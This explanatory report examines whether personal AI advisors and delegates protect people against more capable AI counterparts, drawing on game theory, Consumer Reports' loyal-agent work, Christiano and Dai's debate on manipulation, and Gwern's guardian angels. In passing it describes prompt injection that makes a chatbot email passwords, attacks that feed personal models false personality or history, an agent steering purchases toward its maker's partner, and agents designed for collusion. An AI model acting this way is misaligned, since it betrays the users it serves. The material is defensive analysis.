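# AI Advisors and Delegates as a Defense for People Who Face More Capable AI

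## The problem of being out-modeled and the proposal of an AI advisor

People now buy from, negotiate with and get information from AI systems, and some of these systems can predict a person much better than the person can predict them. Someone in that position is out-modeled. They may bargain badly, overpay or fall for manipulation, and they may never find out. One proposed remedy is to give the person their own AI to advise them or act for them.

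Suppose a buyer is negotiating by message for a used car with a dealer's sales AI that has learned from millions of earlier negotiations. The dealer would accept as little as $9,000. The buyer would pay up to $12,000 but has told nobody. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each side would accept. The $3,000 difference is the surplus, the value that the sale creates for the two sides to split. A price of $10,500 splits it evenly, while a price of $11,900 gives the dealer $2,900 and the buyer $100.

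In ordinary haggling, the buyer is protected mainly by the dealer not knowing the most the buyer will pay. A dealer who holds out for $11,900 will lose the sale if the buyer's limit is $11,000, so a sensible dealer asks for less. An AI that can estimate the limit closely from the buyer's wording and the behavior of similar buyers runs much less risk of losing the sale. The buyer has no comparable estimate of the dealer's $9,000 minimum. The AI here is the buyer's "counterpart", a term that also covers a human or a firm on the other side of a deal or conversation.

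### Reasoning depth and the guessing game

The dealer's advantage comes partly from data and partly from how far each side thinks ahead about the other, which economists describe with the level-k model. A level-0 player acts without strategy, for instance by choosing at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks the best response. A level-2 player picks the best response to level 1, and so on. A player's level is their reasoning depth, the number of steps of "what will they do, given what they expect me to do" that they carry out. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012), a survey of the experimental evidence, places most people between one and three steps. Real level-0 players are rare or absent, and level 0 exists mostly as an assumption that level-1 players make about everyone else.

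The usual demonstration is a guessing game. Everyone in a room names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses two-thirds of 50, about 33, and a level-2 player guesses two-thirds of that, about 22. In general a player at level k guesses

50 × (2/3)^k

which gives about 15 at level 3 and shrinks toward zero as k grows. Zero is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone.

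People's first guesses are usually well above zero. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play in a classroom, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13 at the time) for the winner of each round. In the first round of the two-thirds version, the average guess was 36.73, so the best guess was about 24.5. Nobody chose zero, and at most a tenth of the players reasoned three or more steps.

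A player who knows that all the others are at level 1 guesses about 22 and wins. The others cannot anticipate this, because they assume everyone else is choosing at random, which gives them no reason to expect a deliberate 22. They also cannot counter it while they keep that assumption, since a level-1 player who worked out the 22 and guessed below it would no longer be at level 1.

Reasoning more steps ahead doesn't help on its own, though. Someone who reasons ten steps ahead guesses below 1 and loses to the person who guessed 22. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which leading AI models guessed around 18 and people guessed around 37. In Nagel's classroom, a guess of 18 would also have lost to 22. A player wins by reasoning one step further than the other players, which requires knowing how far they reason. The dealer's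 AI has this information from its record of how buyers behave.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) explains formally why a deeper player can model a shallower one but not the reverse. In its framework, a player at depth k models its opponents as having depth k − 1. A deeper opponent's beliefs include a model of the player, so to represent that opponent correctly, the player would have to represent itself from outside its own hierarchy of beliefs, which leads to paradoxes of self-reference. The shallower player is therefore open to manipulation however carefully it reasons, and a deeper opponent can exploit that careful reasoning. For example, the car buyer might infer from slow concessions that the dealer's reservation price is high. This inference is reasonable against a naive dealer, but an AI that anticipates it can concede slowly to make the buyer draw it.

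The buyer still has one defense in Alon and colleagues' model. They can notice that the dealer's behavior fits nothing they expected, even without understanding why, and can then stop trusting their own reading of the dealer and act defensively, such as by walking out. Both sides then lose the deal, so the threat of walking out limits how hard the dealer can push. Alon and colleagues concede that an opponent who reasons more deeply can allow for this defense too, though with less room to exploit it.

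The depth of a person's reasoning may not be fixed. Crawford and his coauthors suspect that people stop early mainly because they expect others to, and only secondarily because further steps are too hard, though they call the evidence inconclusive. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012) also suggests that expectations matter, since players' guesses in the two-thirds game changed when the experimenters changed what players believed about the others' sophistication. If the same holds for haggling, merely warning a buyer that the dealer's AI is shrewd might close some of the gap, but the buyer still wouldn't know about the $9,000.

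### Forms of help

An AI's principal is the person it works for. The term comes from the law of agency. As *AI Agents are not ready* summarizes it, a principal signals that an agent shall act on their behalf, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. The law places duties on the agent and divides liability among the principal, the agent and the outsiders they deal with. Programmers use "agent" more loosely, for any AI system that takes actions as well as producing text, whoever benefits. Mixing up these two meanings causes a good deal of confusion about consumer agents.

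*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three forms of help by who proposes a move and who decides on it. An advisor proposes a move, such as offering $9,800, and the buyer can send, change or ignore it. A coach comments on the buyer's own proposal. If the buyer drafts an offer of $11,000, the coach might say that it gives too much away, and the buyer then decides what to send. A delegate both proposes and decides, negotiating without asking for approval at each step while the buyer watches or just hears the result. Where the difference does not matter, this report uses "advisor" for all three.

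AI advisors, coaches and delegates are all on the market. Zhu and colleagues match the advisor to the ordinary chatbot, which gives an answer the user can accept or reject. They match the coach to study features such as Google's Guided Learning, which has the user reason before it gives feedback, and the delegate to products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.

An out-modeled buyer who uses an advisor or a coach still makes the final decision, and the dealer's AI can predict what the buyer will do. Using a delegate keeps the buyer's habits out of the exchange, but it also removes the buyer's chance to catch a mistake before it costs money.

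### Who has proposed it

In *Why AI Keeps Failing Society*, a SuperDataScience podcast interview, Alex Pentland, a computational social scientist at MIT and Stanford, says his group asked residents of Washington, D.C., what they wanted from AI in city government. To the experts' surprise, residents wanted AI to defend them against the city. They wanted something personal that would deal with the regulations, fill out the forms and spot opportunities they would otherwise miss.

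Pentland's version of this is the "loyal agent". Legal Tech Monitor's *The Power of Choice* (2025), an account of a talk at MIT, describes an agent that the person would own, that could run on their phone or laptop, and that would use their data without sharing it. It would owe them a legal duty like a doctor's duty to a patient, and Pentland thinks existing law already supplies one. It would choose products by specifications, price and other buyers' experience, and images of smiling people in advertisements would not affect its choices. In Stack Overflow's *How AI is helping us build better communities* (2025), Pentland added that the legality of an action should be decided by a deterministic check that can point to the relevant law, not by a language model.

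Pentland is also wary of delegates. He told SuperDataScience that people need advisors to direct their attention, and that AI should not make the decisions for at least several years because it is not reliable enough.

Pentland's partner in building these agents is Consumer Reports, the American nonprofit that tests products. Its *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes agents that "work for you" from agents that "work on you", and proposes a personal consumer advocate for everyone. These advocates would also look for patterns across many consumers and organize collective action. This may be the most interesting part of the proposal because it addresses the dealer's other advantage, a record of many past negotiations. Buyers who each have only a handful of negotiations to learn from could build their own record by pooling them.

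The plan for a first version is much more modest. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* follows a customer whose dishwasher breaks. The agent finds well-rated models that fit the kitchen, orders one, complains to the manufacturer about a musty smell, checks the return policy and sends the machine back. The development plan starts with research because it is the simplest task; returns are the hardest. The plan postpones negotiation until the basic transactions work, and also postpones dealings among several agents. An agent built to this plan could tell the car buyer which model is reliable and then place the order, but it would not haggle. Consumer Reports' *Meet Your Loyal AI Defender* tells the same dishwasher story as a comic strip, with a superhero who "effortlessly" negotiates the return, which the planned first version could not do. Even without negotiating,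 an agent that places orders and arranges refunds is acting as a delegate, or nearly so, which is in tension with Pentland's advice to let AI inform people and leave the decisions to them.

*Loyal Agents* describes a joint project of Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab that also addresses the worry about trust. The project plans an open, neutral rating service for agents, with tests of their loyalty in simulated settings, and a way for people to grant an agent authority and revoke it. As of Pentland's talk at MIT in November 2025, the first field trials, with volunteer Consumer Reports subscribers, were due in early 2026.

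In legal scholarship, *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) offers a more combative version of the proposal. It argues that rules for institutions' AI are incomplete on their own, and that ordinary people should have trusted personal agents that can question and contest the decisions those systems make about them. The essayist Gwern has proposed "guardian angels", language models trained to emulate one user's values and preferences, partly as a defense against other AI.

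*Design Sketches*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, describes five tools that it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". A recommender picks what to read or watch based on what the user will be glad of weeks later, and a tutor builds a course around the gaps in a person's knowledge. A briefing tool acts like a chief of staff. It gathers the context of a decision, maps who has a stake in it and how much power they have, tests the options for weak points, and returns a short summary that the user can expand. A reflection tool mostly listens, asks questions and occasionally pushes back.

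The last tool, the "guardian angel", is the closest to a defense. It runs constantly on top of mail, chat and documents. It takes in recent messages, their recipients and calendar pressure, and keeps that data on the device where possible. Detectors then look for financial, legal, privacy and other risks, and for signs that the user is tired, rushed or upset. Depending on the severity, the tool does nothing, shows a faint visual cue, asks a gentle question, gives an explicit warning with the analysis behind it, or, if the user has chosen this, messages someone they trust. It might prompt the car buyer to sleep on an offer that the dealer has said expires at midnight.

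Forethought acknowledges that a guardian angel that is often wrong would just be annoying, and that many people will not care enough to seek such tools out. It calls similar tools that constrain or manipulate the user "fallen angels". Forethought set out to prevent unforced errors, the gap between how well people could decide and how well they do, so a system that watches its user for haste has no estimate of the dealer's $9,000. The briefing tool comes nearer to providing what an out-modeled person lacks, because it models the other parties.

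### What the proposals leave open

If the car buyer gets an advisor as capable as the dealer's AI, a condition called parity, the dealer can respond with a better AI, and the buyer can then get a better advisor. The buyer may keep some of the gain in this arms race, or both sides may end up where they started, with two AI systems to pay for. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes research by Pentland and Jiaxin Pei on markets where consumers and merchants both use agents to bargain.

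An advisor is loyal to the extent that it pursues its principal's interests rather than those of its maker, a sponsor or the counterpart. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user is within budget and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. What makes an advisor loyal, and how can its principal tell whether it is?

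Access to a good advisor may also be unequal. Consumer Reports imagines an advocate for everyone, but capable AI costs money, and a dealer can spread the expense over thousands of sales. There could also be an agent-quality gap between richer and poorer buyers, meaning a difference in outcomes that arises because one side's AI is more capable than the other's.

To be useful, an advisor has to know the buyer's finances, tastes and limits, including the $12,000 figure that the buyer told nobody. It will then predict the buyer at least as well as the dealer's AI does, and the buyer will be no better at predicting the advisor than at predicting the dealer's AI. It is therefore unclear whether an advisor makes the buyer harder to exploit or only makes the buyer dependent on a different AI.

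## Arguments on whether an equally capable advisor closes the gap

When two parties haggle over a car, many things besides prediction affect the price. A matching game strips them out. The person secretly picks heads or tails, and the counterpart guesses which. The person wins 1 if the guess is wrong and loses 1 if it is right. If the counterpart guesses correctly with probability p, the person's expected result in each round is

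(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

On average, the person therefore loses 0.6 per round to a counterpart that is right 80% of the time and nothing to one that does no better than chance.

### Private randomness and shared models

Even an advisor that isn't clever can bring the loss down to zero by flipping a coin where the counterpart can't see it and telling the person the result. Reasoning can't predict a fair coin, so the counterpart's reasoning depth stops mattering. People need this help because they are bad at producing random-looking sequences themselves, as Hubáček, Naor and Ullman note in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015). No one can guarantee a result better than zero in this game. To come out ahead, the person would have to predict the counterpart.

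Suppose that the advisor is a language model that always gives the same answer to the same question, and that the counterpart runs the same model. The counterpart asks its copy what it would advise and guesses that the person will do that. If the person follows the advice, the counterpart is right every time and the person loses 1 per round. The person is then worse off than with no advisor, even though the advisor is exactly as capable as the counterpart's AI and may be perfectly loyal. When the person relied on their own habits, the counterpart guessed wrong one time in five.

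Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A counterpart with the same model knows how likely each answer is but not which one the person received. This randomness helps the person only if the odds are close to even. If the model picks heads 70% of the time when asked for a random choice, the counterpart can guess heads every round, and the person loses an average of 0.4 per round. The counterpart also needs to know what the person told the advisor, because a copy of the model won't reproduce advice that depends on private details. A person can therefore safely use the same model as the counterpart, as long as something that strongly affects its output stays secret.

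*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) works out how much secrecy the person needs. Over n rounds, the only equilibrium is for both sides to flip a fair coin every time, which takes n flips each. Suppose the person has only three secret flips and stretches them over ten rounds by some fixed rule. Only eight sequences of play are then possible. A counterpart that knows the rule can list all eight, guess the move that comes next in most of them, and strike out the ones that no longer fit after each round. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining list. The counterpart's expected gain over the game is at least 1 for every missing flip, which here means at least 7 out of a possible 10.

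In long games, keeping such a list takes an impossible amount of computing. Budinich and Fortnow show that a short secret seed is then enough, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Modern cryptography assumes they do. With one, the advisor can stretch the seed into a long sequence that no counterpart with realistic computing power can distinguish from coin flips. Hubáček and colleagues extend the analysis to every repeated two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They find that without one-way functions, a counterpart with realistic computing power could reconstruct the person's few random bits from the moves so far and exploit them.

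In games like these, an equally capable advisor is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect the person. An advisor identical to the counterpart's AI can make things worse, and an ordinary cryptographic random number generator protects the person even from a far more capable counterpart.

Haggling is only partly like this. Hubáček and colleagues also show that some repeated games need only a fixed amount of randomness, however long they last. In these games, each player has an equilibrium in which they get more than the minimum the others can hold them to. Players can then follow a predictable plan and keep each other to it with the threat of punishment. The car buyer and the dealer are closer to this case, since both gain from a sale. The buyer overpays because the dealer can estimate the $12,000 limit, and randomizing does not change that limit. An advisor might word the buyer's messages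 to give less away, but doing that well requires knowing what the dealer's AI would infer from them.

### Recognizing manipulation and producing it

The best-known argument that an equally capable advisor is enough comes from the comments on Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a fictional account of a society that hands more and more decisions to AI systems it can't check. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, asked how people in such a world would avoid AI-powered persuasion without limiting their contact to people and AIs they trust. Christiano answered that automated systems would read most messages before he did and tell him what effect each was meant to have.

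Christiano argued that an equally capable advisor could protect a person from manipulation because recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as generating one. If an attacker's AI can tell that a message will probably get the person to do something for reasons they wouldn't endorse, a similarly capable AI on the person's side can tell too. The clearest case is an attacker that generates many messages and sends the one it rates as most manipulative, since an equally capable defender would rate the messages the same way. The defender can then block the message or respond to the particular trick, for example by explaining the error behind a misleading claim or helping the person stick to a policy on threats.

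Christiano's "big caveat" was that the defender occupies "the position of the interior", a phrase security engineers use for having to guard every point while the attacker needs to find only one weak one. He thought other things partly made up for this. People can ignore strangers, and attackers usually can't force anyone to read a message. Senders who want attention might have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so they would face a penalty for an attack even if the defender noticed it only afterwards. Overall, he thought the problem didn't seem especially hard in principle but might be too hard for civilization to cope with.

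The argument also requires the defender to know what the attacker knows. Christiano states this requirement in a simple model that fits the car buyer. Suppose the advisor is trying to estimate how much the buyer would value the car after careful thought, but can observe only the figure the buyer gives after reading the dealer's pitch. If the pitch raises that figure by $600 on average, and the advisor knows this, it subtracts $600 and the dealer gains nothing on average. If the advisor estimates the effect at $200, its estimate of the car's value to the buyer will be $400 too high on average. A dealer with records of millions of past negotiations will usually know these effects better than an advisor that runs an equally good model without the records.

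Even a perfect correction protects the buyer only if the buyer accepts it. The pitch has still raised the buyer's own estimate of the car's value by $600, and a buyer who overrules the advisor acts on that estimate.

### When nobody agrees on what counts as manipulation

Dai replied to Christiano with an example in which there is no price to check against. An attacker tells its AI to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, over a long period, until he adopts some ideology and starts spreading it to his friends. The AI avoids anything Christiano's filters would flag, and every message looks like part of a normal conversation about what is right. If the attacker's argument rests on a false claim, the claim is philosophical, and neither Christiano nor his AI can detect the error unless they already know which kinds of reasoning lead to true conclusions in philosophy. People have no agreed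 standard for this, so they have no agreed way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

Dai also worried about how the filters would affect honest people. One possible filter would model what each acquaintance might naturally say and flag anything unusual. Someone who had sincerely changed their mind might then hear from their own AI that mentioning their unexpected new view to Christiano would increase their risk of being blocked. Moral debate would depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought. If the early filters were bad, people might also be unable to cooperate on better ones, because any proposal to change them could be part of an attack.

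Christiano answered that his AI would look at the likely effects of a message and wouldn't try to work out whether the sender was malicious. He imagined an attacker that samples a few things a person might plausibly say and always sends the one that pushes hardest toward the conclusion it wants. The defender can see which way each message pushes, but at first it can't tell whether the direction is due to chance. He argued that after a few messages it would notice that they kept pushing the same way.

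A rough calculation supports him up to a point. If each natural message is scored by how far it pushes toward the attacker's conclusion, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 messages will on average score about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The mean of four honest messages has a standard error of half a standard deviation, so four messages that are each the best of 10 will average about three standard errors above the expected score for honest messages. Four honest messages would push that far only about once in a thousand conversations.

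But a more patient attacker can send the better of two messages each time. Each message then pushes only about 0.56 standard deviations further than average, and the defender needs about 30 messages to become equally suspicious. By then the extra pushes add up to about 17 standard deviations, compared with about 6 in the faster attack. If the effects of messages accumulate, the slower attack does more damage before the defender notices.

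The calculation also assumes that the defender knows the natural distribution. A sincere believer's messages might average 1.5 standard deviations toward their cause without any selection. A defender that compared them with the general public's messages would treat every committed person as a manipulator. If it learned each speaker's habits instead, an attacker could pose as a committed believer from the start.

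Christiano conceded much of this. The defender doesn't see the messages that the attacker discarded, so it can't tell a suspicious push from one that good reasoning would produce anyway. He thought this was a problem mainly when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the person and their AI don't. For moral questions, he largely advised waiting. People could tell their AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and could leave the hard questions until after the most dangerous period of AI development. He worried more that people might keep arguing on the internet anyway and tell their AI not to protect them.

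An equally capable advisor seems more likely to close the gap in shopping than in ethics. A buyer can compare a price with what other people paid, and if buyers pooled records of their negotiations, their advisors could learn what ordinary sales messages look like. It's hard to see an equivalent for conversations about religion or politics.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Two years before that exchange, Christiano (2019) put forward a broader version of the parity idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. It concerns competition with unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals people don't share. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much influence. This influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, because people may not yet know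 what they will want it for.

The strategy-stealing argument takes its name from a proof about certain symmetric board games. If the second player had a guaranteed way to win, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy. The argument about AI is much looser. If people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, people could split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group could copy what the AI does. Together, they should then expect to keep about 99%.

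The "similar size" condition matters for an individual. A buyer with one advisor is much smaller than a dealership chain with its own data and computers, and under the assumption the buyer can expect only a share in proportion to their resources. The theorems that inspired the assumption also apply only to a special kind of game, or to a group that already knows the other players' strategies, which an out-modeled person does not.

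Christiano treated the strategy-stealing assumption as something to use in arguments and to try to make true, and his post discusses eleven ways it could fail. Several of these would apply even to people with excellent advisors. People need food and air, so an AI can threaten them in ways they can't threaten it. People also quarrel, follow laws and customs, and slow their AI down by checking its work. Some readers have concluded from these difficulties that the assumption is false.

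Dai's main objection in the comments is that an AI that defers to its user will also defer to the user's mistakes, and will therefore do worse than an AI that doesn't defer. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy, which prevents the user from copying it. Suppose the car buyer's advisor works out that the buyer should refuse a decent offer today, because the dealer's AI will take the refusal as a sign that the buyer has a low limit. A buyer who can't follow this reasoning will accept the offer, and a deferential advisor will let them.

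Christiano replied that he had a broader instruction in mind. The user would tell the AI to make money and to keep them in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company on the grounds that car companies are supposed to be profitable. The AI would choose the means according to what the user would want on reflection, and it would learn from an even smarter AI which resources were worth having. The user therefore wouldn't need to understand the strategy.

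Dai suspected that Christiano assumed narrow instructions when arguing that such an AI was safe and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano agreed that his wording was confusing but doubted that it hid an important problem. Dai's worry still seems right for someone choosing between an advisor and a delegate, because the broad instructions that help a delegate compete also make the delegate harder to supervise.

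In the same discussion, Christiano added that people might also fail by giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A person who picks the wrong advisor could do this on a small scale.

### Gwern's guardian angels

Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2025), an essay revised in June 2026, gives a technical design for the personal defender. Gwern tried to phone a great-aunt, but her voicemail was always full. She no longer trusted herself to recognize scams, so her daughter screened everything for her. Gwern expects to be in the same position within a few years and wants an AI to do the daughter's job.

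The design trains a language model on one person's emails, chat logs and other writing until it can predict what the person would say and judge things by the person's values. Training continues while the person works, a technique called dynamic evaluation, so that each correction changes the model permanently. The model asks the person when it is unsure, and over time these questions should drop to a few hard ones a day. The model would also screen incoming messages and supervise other AI agents, which makes it mostly a delegate.

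Gwern argues that a model that "knew" it was one particular person would be harder to trick. An ordinary chatbot has to serve everyone, so almost any instruction could be legitimate for some user. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, hiding commands in an email or web page that the AI reads. A chatbot might obey a hidden command to email the user's passwords to Russia. The personalized model would have no reason to send such an email, so it would treat the command as more text to read, much as people treat phishing emails. Gwern offers this as speculation and reports no test of it.

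The essay's summary also mentions a "defenders' advantage" that, together with regular upgrades, would let guardian angels keep up with attackers. Gwern gives no argument for this advantage. The closest thing to one is Christiano's list of deposits, legal liability and the freedom to ignore strangers, but these depend more on laws and institutions than on the AI. His caveat about the position of the interior suggests that the attacker could have the advantage.

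Another weakness is that a model that faithfully imitates a person also imitates the habits that make the person predictable. If the model played the matching game as the person would, a counterpart that correctly predicted 80% of the person's moves would predict the model's just as well. If the counterpart stole a copy of the model, it could predict every move, unless the model used secret randomness. Gwern wants the model to do what the person would do, only better, but in a contest, doing better would sometimes mean behaving less like the person.

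Theft of the model is a serious danger because it would contain an extraordinary amount of information about its user. Gwern rejects ordinary cloud services, partly because of the third-party doctrine, under which Americans lose constitutional privacy protection for data they hand to a company. A computer at home is exposed to thieves, relatives and power cuts, and most people don't want to run a server. Gwern therefore expects guardian angels to run on tamper-proof machines in data centers, with encrypted connections and hardware that lets users check what software is running. In online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that attackers could then target the servers and shut down the defenses or turn them against their owners. Another thought providers might compete on security.

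The defense would be expensive. Gwern suggests that designers aim for a system costing more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices, and estimates that continual training at least triples the cost of running a model. The car buyer would save $1,400 by paying $10,500 instead of $11,900, but one month's fee would use up most of that. Prices should fall quickly, although both sides might have to keep paying for upgrades.

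Keeping pace with the best models could be harder. A personal model would naturally start from an open-weight one, which anyone can download and train further. Gwern puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones, and warns that attackers everywhere will therefore soon have today's capabilities. The same delay means that a guardian angel built on an open model could face counterparts 6 to 12 months ahead of it. Gwern hopes that personal training can make up some of the difference, since a model tuned to one user may perform as well as a larger general one. That seems plausible for drafting the user's emails, but in a negotiation, knowing the buyer better does little to help the model predict the dealer.

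Several readers also doubted that personal models would resist manipulation. An attacker might give the model false information about its own personality instead of orders, or offer to teach it to reflect better on its preferences. Other attacks could fake the model's earlier thoughts or mislead it about the date or its current role. One reader described an AI's personality as a thin layer over a system that continues whatever text it receives. If so, a new personality would change which tricks work but not remove the weakness. Continual training could make a successful trick more harmful, because the model might permanently learn the false information.

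A copy might also fail its user without being attacked. People often want things for themselves, so a copy of someone who wants to succeed might want its own success and treat its user as a rival. Even a loyal copy would have to choose among its user's conflicting desires.

Another reader proposed replacing the complete copy with several narrow proxies, each with a limited power of attorney and only the data it needs. A shopping proxy couldn't agree to a legal settlement, and someone who stole it wouldn't get the user's business documents. This would limit the damage from most thefts, but the proxy that haggled over the car would still need to know about the $12,000.

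## Game-theoretic models of buying, instructing and choosing advisors

How much an advisor is worth to the car buyer depends partly on what AI the dealer buys. The buyer must also decide what to tell the advisor, and whom to believe if several advisors disagree. Economists and computer scientists have modeled each of these decisions as a game. The models are much simpler than real markets, but they let researchers calculate when an advisor helps.

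### Buying a stronger agent

Suppose a deal creates a surplus of 100, and the buyer and the dealer split it in proportion to the strength of their AI agents. Each side has an agent of strength 1 and can upgrade it to strength 2 for 10. The table shows what each side has left after paying for any upgrade, with the buyer's amount first.

| | Dealer doesn't upgrade | Dealer upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't upgrade | 50, 50 | 33.3, 56.7 |
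| Buyer upgrades | 56.7, 33.3 | 40, 40 |

Each side does better by upgrading, whether the other side doesn't upgrade (56.7 rather than 50) or does (40 rather than 33.3). Both therefore upgrade, and each ends up 10 worse off than if neither had.

In this example, an upgrade always raises its owner's share by 16.7, so each side will buy one at any price below that. If upgrades cost 1 each, the two sides together waste only 2 of the surplus of 100. The waste is greatest when upgrades cost just under 16.7, because the two sides then spend about a third of the surplus on upgrades that cancel each other out.

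The costs may also differ. A dealer who uses one agent for thousands of sales might pay almost nothing per sale, while the buyer pays 20 for a single purchase. Then only the dealer upgrades, and the buyer is left with 33.3. If the upgrade costs the buyer only 10, it is worth buying, because it leaves the buyer with 40 instead of 33.3. Both sides would have been better off without the race, but once the dealer has upgraded, the buyer can no longer get the even split of 50 by staying out of it.

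The result changes if stronger agents also find better deals. The buyer might not mind waiting three weeks for delivery, for instance, and the dealer might save money by delivering later. If two strong agents find 30 more surplus this way, each side gets half of 130 and pays 10, which leaves 55, so both are better off than if neither had upgraded. Both sides gain from the race whenever the extra surplus is greater than the combined cost of the two upgrades, which is 20 here.

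Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of agents in general as a game of this kind. Each side picks a model, its instructions and its tools, and each side's payoff depends on everyone's choices. In their contract-bargaining example, both sides choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one, and the second side can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Strong models and the tool both increase the surplus, but the tool also shifts bargaining power toward the side that has it. With the payoffs they assume, both sides pick the cheap model, the second side adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. With two strong models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23.

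Whereas the two sides buy too much capability in the upgrade game, in this example they buy too little, because a side that pays for a strong model bears the whole cost but shares the benefit. If an upgrade cost 10, added 15 to the surplus and left the split even, its buyer would get back only 7.5. Neither side would buy it, even though together they would gain 5. People will tend to spend too much on agents that win them a bigger share and too little on agents that make the deal better for everyone. Companies that sell consumer agents may therefore find it easier to charge for tough haggling than for finding the delayed delivery that suits both sides.

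Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator, such as the platform that hosts the bargaining, should influence which agents people use. If the platform in their example bans the price tool, both sides still choose cheap models, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest of any combination of choices, but the side that lost its tool is slightly worse off. If that side is a buyer who has a weaker model than the dealer and was using market prices to resist the dealer, the ban increases total welfare by removing the buyer's defense.

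They also tested mediation on data from an existing benchmark in which 13 language models bargained in pairs. They used each pair's average results as the payoffs for two people who must each choose a model. When the platform restricted both people to Google's Gemini models and excluded one older Gemini model, their combined payoff rose by about 11%. Allowing the older model created a new equilibrium that was worse than having no restriction. In a more flexible scheme, the platform recommended a pair of models and gave out vouchers if both people followed the recommendation. This raised the combined payoff by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original combined payoff.

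The models in this data are well out of date, and a platform would have to redo the calculation whenever a new model came out. If one extra model can turn a gain into a loss, a platform using old data could easily do harm. A platform that sells models also has its own reasons for restricting customers to a single family.

In their survey of open questions for economists, *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that an agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people buy. Agents of one type might work best with each other, as a phone is more useful when friends are on the same network. Another type might do well by exploiting the first. A company that sells agents to competing firms could also design them to keep prices high, which Hadfield and Koh call "backdoor collusion". If car dealers used such agents, buyers could pay more even if every dealer thought it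 was making its own decisions.

Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example of the network effect in which one side wants agents to negotiate in ordinary language and the other wants a fixed format. Each side gets 5 if both use its favorite, 3 if both use the other's, and −2 if they choose differently and the agents can't communicate. A mediator can get both sides to choose ordinary language by promising a bonus of 8 to either side if it alone does so. Ordinary language is then each side's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

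In all of these games, the dealer responds to the buyer's agent by choosing an agent of its own. A real dealer could also make its prices harder to compare or block the buyer's agent.

### Instructing a delegate

People can get a better deal by bargaining through someone who is less eager to agree than they are. Hadfield and Koh trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling and point out that AI makes it easier to apply because the user can, in principle, choose how eager the delegate is. They warn that each side could keep making its delegate more stubborn, in a race to the bottom that destroys the surplus from a deal.

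This could happen in the car sale. Suppose both sides use delegates that settle on the midpoint between the limits they are given. If the buyer gives a true maximum of $12,000 and the dealer a true minimum of $9,000, the price is $10,500. If the buyer instead claims a maximum of $11,000, the price falls to $10,000. The dealer can cancel this by claiming a minimum of $10,000, which brings the price back to $10,500. If the buyer then claims a maximum of $9,900, no price satisfies both limits, and the two sides miss a sale that would have left them $3,000 better off in total.

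Users can gain by lying to their own agent, even when it does its best for them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents that use regret minimization, a common type of learning algorithm. After each round, the algorithm calculates how well each possible move would have done against the other players' moves, and shifts toward the better ones. Over many rounds, its average result becomes about as good as if it had played the best single move every time. Data from online advertising auctions fits this kind of learning quite well.

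In one model, each user gives an agent some information once, such as what an item is worth to them. The agents then play against each other for many rounds, and each user gets the average result, measured by the user's true preferences. A user can gain by misreporting those preferences, even though the agent optimizes for whatever the user has reported. This is possible because each agent adapts to the others without taking into account that they are adapting to it. A user who reasons even one step ahead can report something false that makes their own agent play more aggressively, and the other agent will learn to give way.

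In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms sell the same product. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its agent a unit cost, and the agents learn how much to produce. If both firms are honest, each produces 1/6 and makes a profit of 1/36. If one firm instead tells its agent that a unit costs 3/8, its agent raises production to 1/4, the price falls, and the other firm's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The lying firm's profit rises by 12.5%, to 1/32, while the honest firm loses almost half of its profit.

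The honest firm can lie too, and in equilibrium both firms claim a cost of 2/5 and overproduce. Each earns a profit of 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had told the truth. Their customers benefit because the price drops from about 0.67 to 0.60.

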